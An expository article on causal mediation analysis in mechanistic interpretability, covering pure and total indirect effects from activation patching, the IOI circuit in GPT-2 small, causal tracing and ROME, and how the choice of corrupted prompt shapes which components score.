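# Indirect effects as measures of component importance in neural networks

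## What an indirect effect is and how it applies to a transformer

An indirect effect is the part of a cause's influence on an outcome that passes through an intermediate variable. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that epidemiologists and social scientists use to work out how a treatment produces its effect. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts, use it to score those parts. They change the prompt, record how the model's answer changes, and measure how much of that change passed through one neuron or attention head. Repeating this for every head lets them rank the heads by importance.

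Several different quantities are called "indirect effect", and they can give the same attention head quite different scores. All of them come from the same four runs of the model, so describing those runs clears up most of the confusion.

### Treatment, mediator, outcome

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, uses an example that later authors have kept. A drug treats a disease but causes headaches, and patients with headaches tend to take aspirin. The aspirin may act on the disease itself, or it may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The drug is the treatment, the state of the disease is the outcome, and aspirin is the mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that then changes the outcome.

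Comparing patients on the drug with patients off it gives the total effect, including any effect that comes through changes in aspirin intake. To measure a direct effect, one has to stop aspirin intake from responding to the drug. Pearl does this by giving the drug while holding each patient's aspirin at the dose that patient takes without the drug. He calls the result the natural direct effect. For a controlled direct effect, the experimenter instead picks one dose of aspirin and gives it to everybody. One of these effects can be zero when the other is not. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug helps that patient only when taken with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient is given no aspirin, and the drug does nothing without it. The controlled direct effect is nonzero at any aspirin dose that lets the drug work.

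The indirect effect is harder to isolate, because we can't block the drug's direct effect by holding a variable fixed. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient whatever aspirin they would have taken had they received the drug. Any change in the disease must then come from the aspirin.

This experiment is close to impossible with people because it needs the same patient both treated and untreated. Much of the mediation literature concerns the assumptions under which one can estimate the answer anyway. Neural networks don't have this problem. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the framework to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. It pointed out that an experimenter can compute the model's output for the same sentence under any intervention, as often as needed.

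### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. This vector is the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite the stream; they add to it. In each layer a set of attention heads reads the stream, and each head carries information from other token positions to the current one, in these models always from the same or an earlier position. Then an MLP, a small feed-forward network whose hidden units are the neurons, reads the updated stream and adds its own output. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a test animal, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all. If s is the stream entering a layer, the layer computes

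u = s + h₁(s) + h₂(s) + … + h₁₂(s)

s_next = u + MLP(u)

where each h is one head, and each function includes a normalisation step that rescales its input. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

Any of these parts can serve as a mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) treats the network as a causal graph from input to output, in which a node may be a neuron, a head, a layer or a group of these. An edge links one node's output to a later node's input. Researchers also score learned features, which are patterns of activation that a separately trained model identifies. The term "component" covers all of these.

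Layers only add to the residual stream, so information can bypass any component. For a head, the bypass consists of the incoming stream, which passes on unchanged, and the other heads in the layer. For an MLP, it is just the stream. Changing the prompt alters both what the component adds and what bypasses it, and later layers receive the sum. In general, the effects of these two changes on the output can't be separated and added up, because normalisation, the softmax inside attention and the neurons' activation functions are all nonlinear. For instance, a later attention head multiplies its attention weight on a token by the content it reads there. If the component shifts the attention and the bypass carries the content, the result depends on both.

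### Four runs, five effects

The experimenter needs a clean prompt x that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt x' that does not, but otherwise matches x as closely as the purpose allows. The outcome measure Y is a single number computed from the output, often the difference between two logits. M(x) and M(x') are the activations of component M on the clean and corrupted prompts. Patching means overwriting the component's activation during a run. Earlier activations stay the same, and later ones are recomputed from the altered residual stream.

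Two prompts and two possible values for the component give four runs. The last two columns of the table work them through for a toy model with

Y = 2m + b + 3mb

where m stands for the component and b for its bypass, and both go from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one.

| Run | Prompt | Component M | Toy m, b | Toy Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(x) | clean | left alone | 1, 1 | 6 |
| Y(x', M(x)) | corrupted | set to its clean value | 1, 0 | 2 |
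| Y(x, M(x')) | clean | set to its corrupted value | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Y(x') | corrupted | left alone | 0, 0 | 0 |

Each effect is a difference between runs.

| Effect | Definition | Toy value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(x) − Y(x') | 6 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x') | 2 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(x) − Y(x, M(x')) | 5 |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x') | 1 |
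| Interaction term (INT) | TIE − PIE | 3 |

The PIE corresponds to Pearl's aspirin experiment, in which a patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as a treated patient would. The PDE reverses this, so everything except component M responds to the new prompt. "Direct" here means only that the effect doesn't pass through M, though it may pass through many other components. The PDE is therefore different from the direct-to-output effect that interpretability papers also report, which is the part of a component's own effect that reaches the output without going through later components.

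Written out in full, the interaction term uses all four runs:

INT = Y(x) − Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x')

Adding the PIE and the PDE to this cancels both patched runs. What remains is Y(x) and, counting signs, one negative Y(x'), which is the total effect:

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

In the toy case, this is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. The identity is only arithmetic, so it holds for any network, component and pair of prompts, regardless of what happens between input and output.

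INT measures how far the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the toy case, it comes entirely from the 3mb term. Raising m from 0 to 1 adds 2 when b is 0 and 5 when b is 1. Without that term, PIE and TIE would both equal 2. The interaction can also be negative. If −2mb replaces 3mb, the PIE is still 2 but the TIE falls to 0, because on the clean prompt the bypass cancels everything the component contributes. Anyone looking only at the TIE would then conclude that the component did nothing.

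At the other extreme, the interaction can be the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work without the other. If Y is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, Y(x) is 1 and the other three runs give 0. The PIE and the PDE are therefore 0, while the INT, the TIE and the TE are all 1.

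### Which patch measures which effect

A restoring patch puts the clean activation into the corrupted run, and subtracting Y(x') from the result gives the PIE. A corrupting patch puts the corrupted activation into the clean run, and subtracting the result from Y(x) gives the TIE. The two patches measure different quantities, although their usual names in the interpretability literature, "denoising" and "noising", suggest one operation and its reverse. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference formally, with a proof that separates what the component adds to the stream from what its bypass carries. The restoring patch isolates the effect that runs through the component while the bypass stays in its corrupted state. The corrupting patch measures that same effect plus the interaction.

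The difference between the two numbers is not noise, so averaging over more prompts will not remove it unless the interaction (INT) averages to zero. Because INT also varies across components, the choice of patch can change their ranking.

Getting both takes fewer runs than the table of four might suggest, because every component shares the two unpatched runs. For one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small, scoring all 144 heads both ways takes 2 unpatched runs and 288 patched ones. Subtracting their results then gives PIE, TIE, PDE and INT for every head.

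### One name for two quantities

The phrase "natural indirect effect", or NIE, appears throughout this literature, and authors use it for two different things.

Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" to mean the PIE. But the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had already distinguished "pure" from "total" indirect effects in 1992, and a second convention grew from their work. In *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, VanderWeele (2013) showed that what researchers often take as the indirect effect is the sum of a pure indirect effect and a mediated interaction. In the notation above, TIE = PIE + INT, and in this tradition the TIE is called the "natural indirect effect". The documentation of Stata's *mediate* command lists a "natural indirect effect" and a "pure natural indirect effect" as separate statistics.

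Interpretability papers use both conventions. Vig and colleagues (2020) followed Pearl, so their NIE is a PIE. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) calls the TIE the NIE instead, so that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. The TIE and the PDE always do (5 + 1 = 6 in the toy case), whereas the sum of the PIE and the PDE differs from the total by exactly the interaction (2 + 1 = 3 in the toy case). Vig and colleagues had found that their two effects summed to roughly the total for attention heads, which can only happen where the interaction is small.

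Vaidvanathan and colleagues also use NIE for the TIE because it involves corrupting patches, which they say are more common. Mueller and colleagues write "indirect effect" for the change from patching a counterfactual value into the run on x, which is again the TIE when that value comes from x'. They subtract the patched result from the unpatched one in their equation but do the reverse in their illustration of the same quantity, so a head that supports the behaviour would get a positive score by the equation and a negative score by the illustration.

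VanderWeele's indirect effect, the TIE, is Pearl's natural indirect effect for the reverse change in treatment, with its sign flipped. This follows from Pearl's proof that the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. In the toy case, the reverse change starts from the clean run, where the output is 6. Setting only m back to 0 gives 1, a change of −5, and subtracting −5 from the direct effect of 1 gives the total effect of 6. In a linear system, the effect is the same size in both directions, so the choice of convention did not matter in the older methods of path analysis, which were all linear.

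A paper's label for the score is a poor guide, so it is safer to check which prompt the model is run on while the patch is in place. The score is a PIE if that prompt is the corrupted one and a TIE if it is the clean one.

### A total effect in numbers

An indirect effect is part of a total effect, which Vig and colleagues illustrate with an example from their study of gender bias in GPT-2. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% as the next word and "she" about 22.4%. Their outcome measure, Y, is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", or about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and Y rose to about 13.1.

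The plain difference between those values is about 13. The study reports a total effect of about 92.6 because it divides the difference by the starting value (13.1/0.14 − 1). The researchers chose a relative change because the ratio varies widely from one prompt to another. All the effects for a given prompt share the divisor Y(x'), so the pure indirect, pure direct and interaction parts still sum to the total. However, a score of 92.6 is not comparable with a score in logits from another paper.

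In this example, x is "The man said that" and x' is "The nurse said that". A neuron's pure indirect effect is how much the ratio changes when the model runs on the nurse prompt with that neuron, at the word "nurse", set to the value it takes at the word "man". Over the study's full set of profession prompts, the average total effect was 112.28 for GPT-2 small, against 0.12 for the same architecture with random weights. The bias therefore came from training, and the trained model had a total effect that its components could mediate.

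The total effect can be near zero even when the direct and indirect effects are not, because effects with opposite signs can cancel. Pearl cites an older example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. Components in a network can offset each other in the same way.

### The indirect object identification task

Many of the comparisons between scoring methods use one task on one small model. In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence names two people, repeats one of them, and stops just before the other should appear. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the example

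"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object. "John", the subject, is the plausible wrong answer. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right. The usual outcome measure is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. A corrupted prompt might keep the sentence but use three different names, so that no name repeats and nothing marks "Mary" as the answer.

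*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model does this and found a circuit, a subset of components that together carry out the behaviour. The circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups. The table follows the example sentence roughly in the order information moves through the layers.

| Head group | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | At "and", they store the information that the token before it was "John". |
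| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", they attend to the first and mark the name as a repeat. |
| Induction heads | Also at the second "John", they use what the previous-token heads stored to find the place just after the first "John", a second route to the same information. |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, they pick up the information about the repeated subject (the S in the name) and steer the name movers away from it. |
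| Name movers | They attend to the name that remains and copy "Mary" to the output. |
| Negative name movers | They push the output towards the wrong name. |
| Backup name movers | They contribute to the answer after an experimenter knocks out the name movers. |

Because the groups of heads depend on one another, the task is a demanding test of any score for single heads. An S-inhibition head matters only through its effect on other heads. Nine heads (duplicate-token, induction and previous-token) act one stage earlier and provide input to the S-inhibition heads. A backup head may look unimportant in the intact model. A negative name mover works against the correct answer, so it ranks at the bottom by signed score but may rank near the top by absolute size.

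The backup heads are also less alike than their shared label suggests. Wang and colleagues found them by knocking out the name movers as a group and measuring what the remaining heads then did. They included the eight heads whose direct effect on the logit difference was then more than 2%, but only four of these behaved like name movers. A procedure that scores heads one at a time in an otherwise intact model never measures them under this condition. For this reason, Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the circuit as the nearest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, and use its labels to check what the PIE and the TIE each miss.

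## Which questions about importance an indirect effect answers

Before patching became common, researchers often looked for important parts of a network with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may never use it. Vig and colleagues raised this objection in 2020, arguing that a representation can hold information by coincidence and that it is hard to distinguish what the model has learned from what the probe has learned.

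Attention weights have a similar weakness, because a weight measures how much a head draws from a token but not whether the token's content makes any difference. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied models that had to infer a rule from a few worked examples, or demonstrations. For each head, they measured how much attention it gave to a demonstration and how far its output moved when they falsified that demonstration. The two measurements were only weakly related.

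A patch avoids the problem because it changes the component and reruns the model on the same sentence, so we can compare both outcomes. If the output changes, the change to that activation caused it. This uses the philosopher David Lewis's idea of causation, in which an effect depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. An indirect effect extends this yes-or-no test by measuring how much the output changes.

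### From "changed the output" to "is important"

A single patch shows that changing one component's value to one other value changed one output metric on one pair of prompts. To call the component important for a behaviour, a researcher must also assume that the prompts differ in a way relevant to that behaviour, that the component's effect can be separated from the effects of the components around it, that the model can process the replacement value normally, and that no other component compensates for the change.

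The choice of contrast matters because an indirect effect only measures a component's contribution to the difference in output between two prompts. A component with the same activation on both scores exactly zero, however much the model relies on it. In the indirect object task, the score measures how much a component contributes to the choice of "Mary" over "John". The clean and corrupted prompts both call for a name, so a component that only establishes that the next word is a name scores zero.

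Whenever the interaction term is large, a component's contribution can't be separated from that of the rest of the network. In the earlier toy model, for example, neither the PIE of 2 nor the TIE of 5 measures the component's importance on its own.

If the model never produces the replacement value, later layers receive an input unlike anything in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a state that no input produces. Using the activation from another real prompt is safer, though the patched run still combines values that may never occur together. Adding noise to the input raises a similar concern.

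### Real causes with low scores

Substitutes are the hardest of the four problems, and Mueller explains them with an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. If either one were taken away, the bottle would still break, so by the counterfactual test neither rock caused the breakage. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It could happen in a network if either of two neurons is enough to push a third to the flat top of its response curve, so that losing one makes almost no difference.

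Preemption is a variant in which Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small correspond to Billy's rock.

The score such causes get from a patch depends on the patch's direction. In the table, Y is 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if not. Components A and B are both 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, except in the last row, where B is 0 on both.

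| Arrangement | PIE of A | TIE of A | PIE of B | TIE of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B are both needed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A does the work, and B switches on only if A is missing from the clean run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either of two components is enough to produce a behavior, corrupting one component at a time detects neither, while restoring one at a time detects both. When both components are needed, corrupting detects both and restoring detects neither. This is a good reason to run patches in both directions, as Mueller recommends.

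Neither patch detects the backup in the last row, because its activation is the same on both prompts, so swapping one for the other changes nothing. To find it, an experimenter can remove A first, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers, or force B to a high value that it takes on neither prompt. Mueller also recommends this second option, injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones.

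Mueller also says that simple ablation would reveal A, but this is true only if the backup is weaker than A. A backup that recovers 60% of the lost output leaves A with a TIE of 0.4, and one that recovers all of it leaves A with a TIE of 0. Real backup heads are less clear-cut than this toy example. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that a negative interaction lowers the TIE of these heads below their PIE.

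It isn't clear how often overdetermination occurs in practice. Redundancy is common, and engineers can prune models heavily without much loss of performance. But Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had already documented cases of preemption. Causes in these models usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Mueller objects to accepting a few missed components in exchange for a fast search, because a model may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. The search would then miss more of the components behind those behaviours, which would bias its results.

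A neuron can also get a low score when it strongly drives a second neuron that strongly drives the output, because the first can still have almost no effect on the output. Similarly, if a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives, the boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not save the hiker.

Mueller found a practical case in Pythia 70M, a small research model. An earlier study's circuit for how the model continues numbered lists contained a layer-3 feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that fed into it. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the outcome measure instead of the output, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The earlier circuit had left these features out because their effects on the output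 were too small.

### Five meanings of "important"

Even a trustworthy score answers only some of the questions that people ask about importance.

| Question about a component | Experiment that would answer it | What the PIE and TIE contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Is it necessary? | Take its contribution out of a working run | The TIE measures the loss, relative to the chosen corrupted value |
| Is it sufficient? | Supply its contribution to a failing run | The PIE measures the recovery |
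| Does it hold the information? | Try to decode the information from its activation | A positive PIE shows that later layers can use something in it; a zero settles nothing |
| Is it the place to edit? | Edit there and elsewhere, and compare | Neither measures this |
| What does it write to the output itself? | Follow only its direct route to the logits | Neither isolates this, because both include routes through later components |

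Indirect effects measure degrees of necessity and sufficiency. If the PIE equals the total effect, restoring the component alone recovers the whole difference in output between the prompts. Even then, the component is sufficient only given everything the corrupted run already computes correctly. Similarly, the TIE measures the loss of only what distinguishes the clean activation from the corrupted one, so ablation, which removes the component altogether, can give a different result.

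### Causal tracing

The best-known attempt to get from one of these questions to another is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for the place where a language model keeps its facts. Their main subject was GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each fact, the procedure takes three kinds of run:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", record all activations, and note the probability of "Seattle".
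2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the usual spread of those vectors, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but set the activation at one token and one layer to its value from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as normal, and note how much of the probability returns.

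The score is the probability in the restored run minus the probability in the noisy run, so it is a PIE with noise in place of a second prompt. Meng and colleagues repeated the third step for every token and layer, then averaged the scores over 1,000 facts to get an average indirect effect (AIE) for each token position and layer.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 at the last token of the subject brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring it in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model's prediction comes from there.

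A residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added to it, so the 8.7 points can't be used to tell which component supplied the information. Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and reached only 1.6 for attention. Each of these figures comes from restoring a window of adjacent layers together. Park and Jo (2026) explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that the method does this because one layer's contribution is too small to do much when restored alone.

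To test which path the effect takes, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the subject but froze the MLPs at that token in their noisy state. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers still did. Freezing attention instead made no such difference. So the effect of restoring the stream in the lower layers depends on the MLPs that come after it.

From these results they inferred a mechanism: MLPs in the middle layers receive a representation of the subject and output memorised facts about it, and attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. This is a claim about weights, but the patches changed only activations. Noise on the subject hides which building the prompt is about, so a restored activation could help by identifying the Space Needle again, while a later layer supplies the link to Seattle. The frozen-MLP experiment makes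 it more likely that the middle MLPs supply that link, but it doesn't show that their weights store the fact.

Meng and colleagues knew that they needed a test on the weights, and developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) for it. ROME treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns a key vector k, standing for the subject, into a value vector v, standing for what the model recalls. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME searches for a value v* that makes "Paris" the likely answer. It then changes W so that

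W_new k* = v*

while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

On CounterFact, a test set of false facts, ROME scored 89.2 on a measure that combines success on the edited prompt, success on paraphrases and no change for similar subjects. The next best method scored 66.9. Meng and colleagues also tried edits at each layer and token. Edits at the last subject token in the middle layers worked best, with generalisation to paraphrases peaking at layer 18. This matched the tracing averages, and they took the match as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

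### Does tracing find the place to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing results can match the layers that editing methods usually change on average, but not for individual facts. Tracing effects peak at different layers for different facts, and many of the peaks lie outside the usual editing layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at a layer where the tracing effect for that fact is strong.

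They tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 facts that it could complete correctly. For each fact, they ran ROME at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the probability of the new, false answer, divided by the largest possible rise. They compared this with the tracing effect at the same layer, taking the highest value over all tokens and dividing it by the total effect of the noise.

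At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those last figures are less striking than they look, because ROME succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, with average scores above 96%, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the poor results at the last layer. But the other measurements don't have this ceiling, and they support the same conclusion. When Hase and colleagues scored edits by their success on paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

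They also considered that injecting a false fact might be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so they tried four other editing problems. On each, they tested ROME, MEMIT (a multi-layer version of ROME), and two forms of fine-tuning.

| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer likely | 0.2 points |
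| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer that the noisy prompt gave | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make the true answer likely on the noisy prompt | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it matches the conditions of causal tracing most closely, and tracing helped most there. Even for fact forcing, a researcher would have done better to ignore the tracing result and always edit an early-to-middle layer. The main finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with a different window of restored layers, for the 74 facts with tracing effects concentrated in a few layers, and when Hase and colleagues set activations to zero instead of restoring them.

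Their explanation is that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing finds where an activation carries information about the fact, while editing needs a place where a change can override what the other layers contribute. Because layers add to a shared stream, an edit can do this in many places. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed across the middle layers wherever the tracing peak falls. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using tracing to choose a layer than against the idea that middle MLPs can hold facts.

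This finding also has little bearing on which token to edit. ROME works better on average at the last subject token, as tracing suggested, though Hase and colleagues note that nobody had checked this for individual facts. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and two older models, and they warn against extending it to other kinds of knowledge or much larger models.

Mueller wondered whether missed causes could explain part of the mismatch. Overdetermination is a better explanation for experiments that zero activations than for tracing, because a restoring patch gives full credit to each of several sufficient causes. If the two questions differ, it also follows that a successful edit does not prove that a localisation was right. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) takes its title from this issue.

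### Tracing and editing in 2026

Some editing methods still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026) traces six models and, in each, edits the block of adjacent layers with the largest summed indirect effect. A sum over many facts is steadier than the peak for one prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three differently worded prompts, and the peak fell at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. For the Space Needle, it moved from layer 18 to layer 14. These are single examples, and the prompts are not all exact paraphrases. Still, if the peak marked the one layer where a fact is stored, rewording the prompt should not move it so far.

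Park and Jo used both tracing and editing to compare two masked diffusion models with two conventional models of the same size. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides instead of always predicting the next token. Tracing identified the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token in all four models, and edits worked best in roughly the same region. But the best layers for editing didn't exactly match the tracing site, so Park and Jo chose them by testing edits directly.

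Edits at a shared location did not always have the same result, either. They succeeded in both kinds of model when the new answer was a single token, but with longer answers they deteriorated much more sharply in the diffusion models. Park and Jo traced this to computing the edit as if the whole answer were still hidden, when the model actually fills it in over several steps. Including those partly filled states in the computation restored much of the performance. The location was suitable, and an indirect effect could not have revealed the problem with the computation.

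### When a restoring patch removes the problem

Jiao and colleagues' study of conflicting demonstrations shows the difference between a component's total effect and what the component itself writes to the output. They gave four models, with up to 8 billion parameters, two types of puzzle. In one, a question mark stood for an unknown operation, so a model had to infer addition, for example, from demonstrations such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and apply it to a new pair of numbers. In the other, the models had to learn the meanings of invented words. One false demonstration among several correct ones lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, 81% of the wrong answers followed the false rule.

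Probes could detect both rules in the early and middle layers, but a clear preference for an answer appeared only in the late layers. Jiao and colleagues concluded that earlier heads take in the conflicting evidence and later heads fail to resolve it. They wanted to find those later heads.

Jiao and colleagues rejected patching, although their matched prompts made it an obvious choice. If a restoring patch gives an early head its activation from the prompt without the false demonstration, less of the conflict reaches the later heads. The answer improves and the early head gets a high score, even though it does not resolve the conflict. They call such heads systematic false positives.

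Whether the label is fair depends on the question. The early head's PIE correctly measures how much restoring that head helps. It is misleading only as evidence that the head settles conflicts. Patching a late head doesn't show whether that head settles conflicts either, because its clean activation comes from a run with no conflict.

Instead, they multiplied each late head's output by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. This gives the head's direct contribution to the logits of the correct and false rules, excluding its effects through later components. They then ranked heads by how much less their contributions favored the correct rule when one demonstration was false. The method does not change the heads' inputs, but it misses any head that helps resolve the conflict by influencing another.

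Since this score does not establish causation, Jiao and colleagues checked it by switching off the top-ranked heads on the arithmetic task. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, removing five of them improved performance under conflict by 10.3%, while removing five random heads made it slightly worse. In the other three models, removing five to ten heads produced gains of 0.9% to 4.3%, with margins of error of roughly 0.9 to 1.5 points. They make their case against patching by argument alone and report no patching-based ranking of the same heads, so it is unknown how many false positives one would have contained.

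## Choosing the prompt pair and the outcome measure

Because a component with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, whoever writes the corrupted prompt decides which components can score at all.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how the corrupted prompt determines which components patching finds. Their example is "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the corrupted prompt is about the Louvre, patching finds the components that deal with the landmark. If it is an Italian translation, patching would instead find those that track the language, and the change may not affect recall of the fact. If "in the city of" becomes "in the country of", patching finds the components that select which fact about the Colosseum to recall. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026)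 uses two corruptions for the same reason. One changes the symbol that labels the correct answer, and the other changes the answer's content.

### Two ways to corrupt the IOI prompt

In the indirect object task, the clean sentence names John and Mary, then John again. One common corruption swaps the names, so that Mary appears twice and "John" becomes the right answer. Another uses three unrelated names, such as Alice, Bob and Carol. Wang and colleagues called this kind of prompt pABC.

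Using unrelated names reveals the heads that detect the repetition. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by TIE on 1,000 such pairs, with the logit difference as the outcome measure. The four S-inhibition heads ranked 1st, 3rd, 4th and 6th, and the four induction heads ranked 2nd, 8th, 9th and 22nd. The known circuit has 26 heads, and all the duplicate-token and previous-token heads were also in the top 26. When they swapped the names instead, all four induction heads fell out of the top 26, including head 5.5 (layer 5, head 5, counting from zero), which had ranked 2nd.

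This is probably because a name repeats in both prompts of a swapped pair. A head that signals only the repetition has much the same activation on both prompts, so patching it changes little. With unrelated names, a name repeats only in the clean prompt.

However, "swapping the names" can mean two things, and they don't hide the same heads. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed only the second "John" to "Mary", and head 5.5 was among the few heads that stood out. They used restoring patches, but the patch direction is unlikely to explain the conflict, because Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that both directions rank heads almost alike when the names are swapped. The prompts may explain it, though Vaidvanathan and colleagues say only that "the name tokens are swapped". If they exchanged John and Mary throughout the sentence,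 the repeated name came first in both prompts, and a head that signals the position of the repeated name would have signaled the same position both times. In Zhang and Nanda's version, the repeated name moves from first place to second.

Zhang and Nanda also tried replacing the first two names with random ones and leaving the second "John" unchanged. The table compares the three corruptions, with the logit difference as the measure for all three.

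| Names in the corrupted prompt | Patch | Heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, then Mary | restoring | Three S-inhibition heads, one induction head, one of the three name movers, both negative name movers |
| Alice, Bob, then John | restoring | All three name movers and both negative name movers, but no other head |
| Alice, Bob, then Carol | corrupting | All the S-inhibition, induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads |

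In the second row, the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so restoring an S-inhibition head can change where the name movers attend but can't give them the name to copy. Restoring a name mover's own output supplies the name directly.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise making narrow changes to the prompt during exploration, because these help show which information a component responds to. To confirm that a circuit is complete, they advise using a wide range of changes. For the IOI task, this means changing one name at first and all of them later. Zhang and Nanda likewise recommend corrupting different tokens in turn.

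Even the choice of words within a fixed template can change which components a search selects. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C, and must continue with D. They drew the tokens from four bands of training-data frequency, plus a control group, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The selected edges differed between bands, and rare tokens gave larger circuits. But edges specific to one band also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different edges. Two lists of top edges can therefore differ because of how the researchers sampled the tokens, even if the model does the same thing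 in both cases.

### Noise or a replacement token

Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing. This works for any sentence because it doesn't require a similar replacement word or phrase with the same number of tokens.

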